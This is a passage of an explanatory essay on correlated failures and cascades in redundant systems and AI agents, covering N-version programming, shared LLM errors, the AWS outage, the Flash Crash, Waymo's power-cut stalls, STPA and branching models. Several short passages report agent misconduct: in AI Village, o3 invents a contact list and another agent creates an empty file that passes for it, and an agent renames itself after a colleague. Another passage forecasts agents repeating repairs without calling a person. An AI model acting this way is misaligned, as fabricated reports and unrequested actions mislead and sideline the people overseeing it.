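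Some vendors still multiply agents' error rates as if the agents failed independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vote among up to 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, makes only 3.4 errors per million. The paper's formula for correlated errors includes a shared term, the correlation times the error rate. The paper puts the correlation between different model families at 0.08, so this term is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million.

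### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a vote on the outputs. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts help because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically carry over to software, which fails because of faults in its design.

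Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more.

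Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, and eight failed together in two cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification.

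Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the task was small, the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also found no sign that those experiments had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs did test this and, like Knight and Leveson, found that the failures were not independent.

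The reply also contains figures that support voting. A single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while a vote among three programs failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed fewer than two times per million cases. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that nobody should calculate the reliability of voting by assuming independence, not that voting was useless.

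*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed on the same test case in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Shape of Code split the results by language and found that, in each language, at least 424 of the 429 cases caused two or more programs to fail, so changing the language gave almost no protection against shared failures.

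Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the results were all-or-nothing. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 cases each, nearly every case on which a vote could have gone wrong.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

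Shared errors can easily exceed the rate expected from random choice, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But the reason for a shared error doesn't matter to a user who relies on one model to check another. Teams of better models can still be more reliable despite the trend. If p falls from 10% to 5% while β rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the shared term βp falls from 2% to 1.5%. The shared term drops by only a quarter while each model's error rate halves, so adding a checker brings less benefit.

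Models often grade other models' work, and shared errors distort the grades. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models weaker than that one scored too high, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever it had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions it had missed.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

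k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 people. But on items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

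Results on other tasks are similar. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

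The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models were all wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, but that no question in a multiple-choice science set was missed by every model. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model was wrong on the same ten. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often every checker fails on open-ended work, perhaps because some models guess the right option.

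### Monoculture and shared suppliers

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. This need not raise the average error rate, but it makes errors more likely to happen at the same time. If 900 retailers each use a separate forecaster that fails independently one day in 100, about nine forecasters fail on a typical day. If all 900 use one forecaster with the same failure rate, they all get a failed forecast on about one day in 100 and none do on the other days.

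Using different models does not fully prevent redundant components from failing together. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

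Many AI systems also depend on the same cloud provider. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia took down many unrelated applications, including the AI search engine Perplexity. According to Amazon, redundant copies of a program maintained the internet address records for one of its databases. One copy ran late and wrote an old record over a newer one. Another then deleted the old record as out of date, which left the database with no address. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed. The redundant copies had helped start a cascade inside Amazon, which its customers experienced as a common-cause failure.

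### Which kinds of diversity help

The usual remedy is to combine models from different companies, but the benefit is modest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

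where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly.

The formula helps to explain this result. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad forecasts, the same fall in ρ would reduce the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. The lamp shops would get as large a reduction by keeping two similar reviewers and cutting each one's miss rate from 10% to 8%.

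Choosing redundant models more carefully can reduce their shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together. Answers that compress well together have more structure in common, even if their meanings differ. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in meaning alone did not reduce shared errors.

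When AI writes redundant programs, the choice of model affects whether they fail together more than the programming language or the wording of the request does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among five programs raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

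Diversity can also lower accuracy if the models differ in quality. In Chen's tests on hard questions, a vote among three models was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. Among models of similar quality, a mixed team of three beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that several models from one family can also outvote a better model on questions about images.

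A checker that works in a completely different way may help more than another language model. For example, the bank's fixed payment limit doesn't depend on the forecast, so misreading a column heading there can't affect it.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. Similarly, any one of the lamp shops' reviewers can stop a forecast. They let through about 2% of bad forecasts, while a majority vote would let through almost 4%. However, the stricter rule also stops more good forecasts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that shared errors can change how many approvals a committee should require.

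### Why there may be no warning

A large cascade starts as a small one, so an organisation may see several small cascades stop before one grows. But a common cause can make every component fail at once, with no small cascades beforehand. The table shows what the three reviewers would do with 1,000 bad forecasts, using the figures from the start of this section.

| Reviewers that miss the error | Independent misses | A fifth of misses from a shared cause |
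|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 759 |
| One | 243 | 202 |
| Two | 27 | 18 |
| All three | 1 | 21 |

The shared weakness makes complete failures about twenty times more common but partial failures rarer. Someone who counted only the near misses, in which one or two reviewers overlooked the error and another caught it, would wrongly conclude that the reviewers with the shared weakness were safer.

Comparing the reviewers in pairs doesn't show how often all three fail together, either. Suppose each reviewer misses 100 bad forecasts and each pair has 20 misses in common. All three reviewers miss 20 forecasts if every pair shares the same 20, but none if each pair shares a different 20. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a group of three or more fails together. Measuring this requires testing the whole group on many cases with known answers. Even if the models never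 all fail on the same question in a set of 130, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 3%.

Redundant checkers normally reveal an error by disagreeing, so an error they share can go unnoticed. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models accept both statements, we can tell that they share an error without knowing which statement is true. But the test misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two correct models.

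Testing before use can miss shared faults too. A program that fails 700 times in a million has an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove mistakes unique to one program more readily than misconceptions that programmers share, so a higher proportion of the remaining faults would be shared. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently.

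Components that share a fault can still fail one at a time. In the 1986 experiment, the cosine mistake made each of the four affected programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same case only eight times. Anyone who had traced one of the individual failures to its cause could have searched the other programs for the same mistake.

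## Accidents in which every component works as designed

In some accidents every machine does what its designers intended and the harm comes from how the machines act on each other, so searching for a shared fault does not help. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The most probable cause is that sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, and the landing software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines some 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could give such signals, and the software met its written requirements.

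Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-author of the 1986 experiment on redundant programs, discusses the lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In her theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident is a loss of control over a process, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

### Control loops

In STAMP, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The lamp shops' purchasing agent, for example, controls the stock of lamps by placing orders. It keeps a record of how many lamps the shops have and how many are on the way, which Leveson would call its process model (distinct from the language model that runs the agent). The agent updates this record before the next order, using delivery notes and sales files as feedback.

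If feedback to a stock-ordering agent is late, missing or misread, the agent's record no longer matches the real stock. The agent may then place an order that fits its record but not what is on the shelves. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, traces the warning about this kind of error to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 about machines that act correctly for a world they are no longer in.

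Leveson distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. A car's automatic brake can illustrate them:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires: the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.
- It gives an action that creates a danger: the car brakes hard on a clear motorway.
- It gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order: the car brakes after it has reached the crossing.
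- It stops the action too soon or continues it too long: the car releases the brake while still rolling.

Controllers also have their own controllers. For example, a manager sets the purchasing agent's spending cap, and laws constrain the manager. The theory's breadth is a strength, but it is also a weakness because with hindsight one can describe almost any accident as a loss of control. The theory is useful only if it reveals something that a search for broken parts would miss.

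### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the event. Its explanation involves automated trading but doesn't depend on machine learning.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule is reasonable if high volume means there are many buyers, but that day volume was high for another reason.

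Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts only briefly. They soon resold them, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 contracts. This reselling counted as trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let b be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, r the number of times traders resell each contract from the program, and s the program's sales per minute. The program settles where

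s = 0.09 × (b + s + rs)

If b is 10,000 and nobody resells, s is about 990. With five resales per contract, s is about 1,960, even though no new buyer has arrived. Above about ten resales per contract, the program's sales keep growing without leveling off.

In an earlier, similar sale, people and programs had considered price and time, and the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took about 20 minutes. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, and another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before its low. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

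At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the selling program kept running until about 2:51. The pause gave other buyers time to arrive while the fast traders could not react to each other.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual pattern when prices fell, which supports the view that no program malfunctioned. American authorities later prosecuted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these orders had added to the imbalance that day. Experts still disagree about how much the large sale and Sarao's orders each contributed, but on either account the trading programs worked as designed.

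### The AWS outage and metastable failure

In October 2025, redundant copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) left a database without an address, causing an outage. The outage involved only ordinary automation, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* mentions no machine learning in the chain of events.

One program writes plans that list the current addresses of the database service DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, and each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran into unusual delays. Newer plans appeared in the meantime, so its process model had become out of date by the time it wrote the record. A second copy had just finished applying a newer plan and was deleting old ones, including the plan the first copy had just put in force.

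From 11:48 p.m. the database had no address. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. AWS calls the cause a "latent defect", and most programmers would call it a bug. But each rule was sensible by itself, since a program should check that its plan is new and should delete old plans. The defect was in the timing between the two copies, and either copy would probably have passed a test on its own.

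Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers continued to have trouble for nearly 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m. The first reason was a program that manages Amazon's physical servers. It holds a temporary registration, or lease, for each server and needs the database to renew it every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the night. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

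AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the machines that ran the program, which cleared the machines' queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. The backlog then moved to the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers, and that program did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m.

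Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Retries are a common cause of the loop.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and customers send 70. Each customer waits ten seconds for an answer and then resends the request, up to twice. If the server stops for one minute, the queue grows to 10,500 requests: 4,200 originals, 3,500 first retries and 2,800 second retries. When the server restarts, a new request waits 105 seconds. Its sender will have resent it twice and given up long before then, so 210 requests a second arrive at a server that can handle 100. The original fault is gone, but the server now processes only requests that nobody is waiting for.

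Emptying the queue solves the problem at once, because the server can easily answer 70 requests a second. Admitting only 30 new requests a second also works, but slowly. Even with two retries each, they add up to 90 requests a second, so the queue shrinks by ten a second and takes more than 15 minutes to clear.

Below about 33 new requests a second (100 divided by three attempts), the server recovers from any stoppage without help. Between 33 and 100, it works normally until something disturbs it for long enough, and then it stays down. A long period of good service therefore doesn't show which range the server is in. Neither does a short stoppage that clears up by itself, since it may simply have been too short to keep the server down.

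*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade to such failures, and finds that retries sustained more than half of the incidents studied at various organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier outage, on 20 September 2015, that also spread to other services relying on DynamoDB.

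### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its driverless taxis spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars rely heavily on machine learning to perceive the road and drive, but the bottleneck that evening was a queue for human attention.

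A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If uncertain, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. This worked for about five hours. At around 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the cars could usually manage the junctions, but a car that had asked for confirmation could not proceed without it.

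The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If each check took 30 seconds (an invented figure), together they could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars were out at once and each asked about once every six minutes, they would use all of that capacity and leave nobody for other cities. Any further requests would lengthen the queue, and each waiting car would be standing in traffic.

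The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on unaided, and Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Only 829 cars were there, so SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. The hotline was the safeguard for stuck cars, but it became overloaded in the same hours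 as the remote assistants. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, because the cars were still on the streets.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require someone to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistants handle each car separately.

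Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That success was misleading, because a small power cut leaves the assistants with time to spare. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times but got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. That incident exposed the weakness in the hotline but not the one in the confirmation checks.

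Many companies plan to keep their AI agents safe by making them ask a person before a risky step. Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review. The San Francisco case shows that requests may also arrive together, because the same outside event makes every agent uncertain at once. The average number of requests per day is then a poor guide to how many reviewers an organisation needs.

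Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. At the hearing covered by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a company director explained that Waymo can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals do not need to ask for help. This removes the queue but introduces a common cause of failure, because a mistaken notice would mislead every car that received it. The remedies are also specific to power cuts. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the celebrations of 4 July 2026, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for state standards covering major events as well as emergencies.

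### Circuit breakers, limits and isolation

The five-second trading pause of 2010 is a standard example of a circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity when some measurement crosses a limit. In software, a circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing, waits a while, and then lets a trial request through. A rate limit slows traffic without stopping it. To end a general failure, AWS engineers limited requests at 4:14 a.m., accepting that many would be refused. Customers received "request limit exceeded" errors for hours afterward, and the engineers did not remove the last limits until 1:50 p.m.

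However, a safeguard can do damage when the measurement it acts on is wrong. AWS's load balancers share incoming traffic among servers, and a separate system checks the servers' health and takes bad ones out of use. On the morning of the outage, new servers came into service before their network settings had reached them. Nothing was wrong with the servers, but they alternately failed and passed their health checks. The repeated changes in status overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic switch that took working capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too few servers for their traffic. Engineers turned the automatic switch off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove.

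Something similar happened to individual shares in the Flash Crash. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Each pause protected the firm that made it. But unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped both buyers and sellers, these pauses removed mainly buyers, and together they left some shares with almost none. Sell orders then matched placeholder offers to buy, some as low as one cent, that nobody had expected to be used. Regulators counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

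Traders can also react to the safeguard itself. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets on 4 January, its first day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended it that evening. Critics argued that investors had hurried to sell before the limit could trap them. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers for resources that many companies' agents share, such as a pool of computing credits. These would slow the agents, then restrict them, then pause the whole system. The exact trigger points would stay secret so that agents could not exploit them. Secrecy would have helped in China, but it also makes stoppages harder for honest users to plan for.

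Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. AWS divides its services into separate regions, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies during the outage. Virtual servers already running in Virginia also kept working. But a hidden dependency between regions can still let a failure spread. Some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Virginia.

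AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond, but the system responded with incorrect results, and the site locked out legitimate users. Language models rarely fail by not responding, so a bypass like this would give little protection between AI agents.

### Hazard analysis for two interacting agents

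The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's four-step method for finding such problems in advance. The example here uses the lamp shops' purchasing agent and an invented agent that handles orders at the lamp factory.

The first step is to define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that the shops pay for lamps they cannot sell. The hazard is that total lamps on order exceed what the shops can sell in three months, and the safety rule is that this must never happen.

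In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The purchasing agent sends orders and receives confirmations. The factory's agent receives orders, checks stock and instructs the warehouse. A shop manager and a factory manager supervise the agents. The shop manager sees a weekly summary and the factory manager sees total sales, but neither sees both agents' records.

The third step takes each control action and asks how each of the four kinds of unsafe action could arise. For the purchasing agent's orders, the answers might be these:

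| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent places no order although the shops will run out before the next delivery |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The agent orders 500 lamps when 500 are already on the way |
| Wrong time or order | The agent places a new order before the factory has confirmed that it cancelled the old one |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent leaves a weekly standing order running after demand has fallen |

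The fourth step looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. For example, the purchasing agent might order lamps that are already on the way because it resends any order that isn't confirmed within ten minutes, a sensible precaution against lost messages. Suppose the factory's agent treats every message as a new order, which is also sensible if customers never send duplicates. It confirms orders within five minutes on a quiet day but needs an hour on a busy one, by which time the purchasing agent has sent the order six times and the factory prepares 3,000 lamps. If other customers' agents do the same, the factory's agent becomes busier and confirms more slowly, as in the AWS outage.

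Neither agent has malfunctioned. The remedy is to number each order, so that the factory can ignore repeats, and to cap total open orders through a control outside both agents.

In a second scenario, agents could interpret the same order differently. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that exchange a record: coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026. One agent reads it as 18 bags on 7 March and the other as 18 crates on 3 July. The record satisfies the required format, so a format check would find nothing wrong.

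Feedback can also mislead agents because it is their own output. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, according to Reid and colleagues. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Unlike the duplicate orders, this case began with an ordinary error, but an analyst could have found the loop that sustained it by asking where each agent's feedback came from.

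The older and more common method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and often ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. FMEA would produce entries such as "purchasing agent orders the wrong quantity" and "factory agent does not respond". A careful analyst might add "factory agent responds late" and trace the duplicates to it. But FMEA starts from components that fail, and a confirmation that takes an hour on a busy day may be within the factory's specification.

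Evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is mixed. Leveson reports comparisons in which it found the hazards they had found, plus others. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and got broadly similar results. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so a company with 200 scenarios and money to fix 20 needs some other way to choose.

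STPA is also difficult to apply to language-model agents. It requires a list of control actions, and an agent with a browser and a command line can do things that nobody would list. For example, the chat administrator renamed itself after the colleague it was supposed to find. Analysts can shorten the list by giving an agent fewer tools. The agent's process model is also hard to examine, because only part of it is in readable text and the rest is in the language model's internal activity.

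The remedies for the duplicate orders also need someone with the authority to impose them. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by who has that authority: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The lamp shops can cap their own spending, but order numbers work only if the factory cooperates, which puts that remedy in the middle tier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same group, covers only the first tier and concludes that even there a collection of safe agents may not be safe as a whole. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm a mistake could do.

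Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute for communication systems in Berlin, start instead from patterns that can arise when many agents interact, and imagine how each could appear in a particular field. In a smart electricity grid, for instance, trading agents might all make the same move and destabilise prices, or keep prices high without agreeing to. They also include slow damage to society, which has no single moment at which a circuit breaker could trip. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, analysts can use them to identify possible hazards for STPA's first step, but not to estimate how often to expect them.

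### AI agents as operators

People made the decisive repairs in the AWS outage, but some engineers now want AI agents to take over that work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, to let agents respond first to every alarm and call a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, accepts that this will often work. A controller must be complex to handle many different situations, and AI agents are complex enough to try.

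Hochstein worries that an agent will sometimes attempt a repair without calling anyone, make things worse, and try again. The people who eventually join in then have to understand both the original problem, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed. They might even have to contend with agents that keep repeating the same repair. This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of it happening. But the mechanism is familiar, since repeated repairs can add load just as repeated requests do.

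Aviation has more experience with automation that corrects other automation. Woods, who studies how people and machines work together in emergencies, summarises Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automatic system hid another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. Safeguards against failed automation sometimes failed too, or raised false alarms that led crews to do the wrong thing. Connections between systems could also turn equipment meant to be redundant into a single point of failure. Because all 18 cases were incidents or accidents, we cannot use them to estimate how often automation prevented one.

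Woods recommends that every operator, human or machine, act before it runs out of capacity, and that designers test how well agents coordinate when something interrupts their work. He also wants displays that show people what each automatic system will do next. AWS's engineers were able to end the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. because they had worked out which safeguard was removing healthy servers and had a way to switch it off. If several AI agents had been making repairs at once, the engineers would also have needed to know what each agent was about to change.

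## How large a cascade can grow, and what small ones reveal

An AI agent that tries to repair a fault may fix it or cause new ones. Whether the failures die out or take down the whole system depends largely on the propagation rate, λ, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Engineers can estimate λ from small cascades, which are common, and use it to predict large ones, which are rare. The method has worked fairly well for power lines, but it fails badly in systems that absorb every failure until their spare capacity runs out.

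### The branching model

Suppose that one failure directly causes λ others on average, that each of those causes λ more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

Researchers call this model a branching process and have also used it for family trees, cosmic rays and epidemics. To find how often cascades of each size occur, they usually assume that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution. This is reasonable when a failure has a small chance of affecting each of many components. The chance that a cascade has exactly n failures is then (λn)ⁿ⁻¹e^(−λn)/n!, which gives these figures for cascades that start with one failure:

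| λ | Average number of failures | Stops after the first failure | Reaches 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

The average does not describe a typical cascade well. At λ = 0.9 the average is 10 failures, but more than half of all cascades end after one or two, and a few very large ones pull the average up. This pattern is called a heavy tail. At λ = 1 the chance of reaching at least n failures is about 0.8/√n, so cascades of 10,000 or more are still a tenth as common as cascades of 100 or more.

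Above λ = 1, some cascades grow until they run out of components, but many still die out early by chance. At λ = 1.2, about 69% of initial faults lead to only a small cascade, so three small cascades in a row would occur about a third of the time. Ten in a row would occur only about 2% of the time, so seeing ten would be fairly good evidence that λ is below 1.2.

In the model, a barrier helps most when λ is close to 1. If each bad forecast reaches three agents and each has a 30% chance of acting on it, λ is 0.9. A check that stops half of these errors lowers λ to 0.45 and cuts the average cascade from 10 failures to 1.8. If λ were 0.2 to begin with, the same check would lower the average only from 1.25 to 1.11.

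### Estimating λ from small events

Suppose the company that forecasts for the lamp shops records 1,000 failed tasks in a year. Engineers find that 400 of them began independently and that the other 600 each followed from an earlier failure. All 1,000 could have caused further failures, so

λ = 600/1,000 = 0.6

The estimate works even if none of these failures is serious. At λ = 0.6, about one initial fault in 200 should grow to 20 failures or more, and about one in 17,000 should reach 50. With 400 initial faults a year, the company would see a cascade of at least 20 failures about twice a year but would wait about 40 years for one of at least 50. It can therefore estimate the risk of the larger cascade before it has ever seen one.

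This only works if λ stays the same as a cascade grows, and if the engineers can tell which failures caused others. Common causes make the second condition hard to meet. If 50 agents misread the same file within an hour, engineers reading a log sorted by time may conclude that the first failure caused the other 49. Their estimate of λ would then be too high.

### Testing the model on power lines

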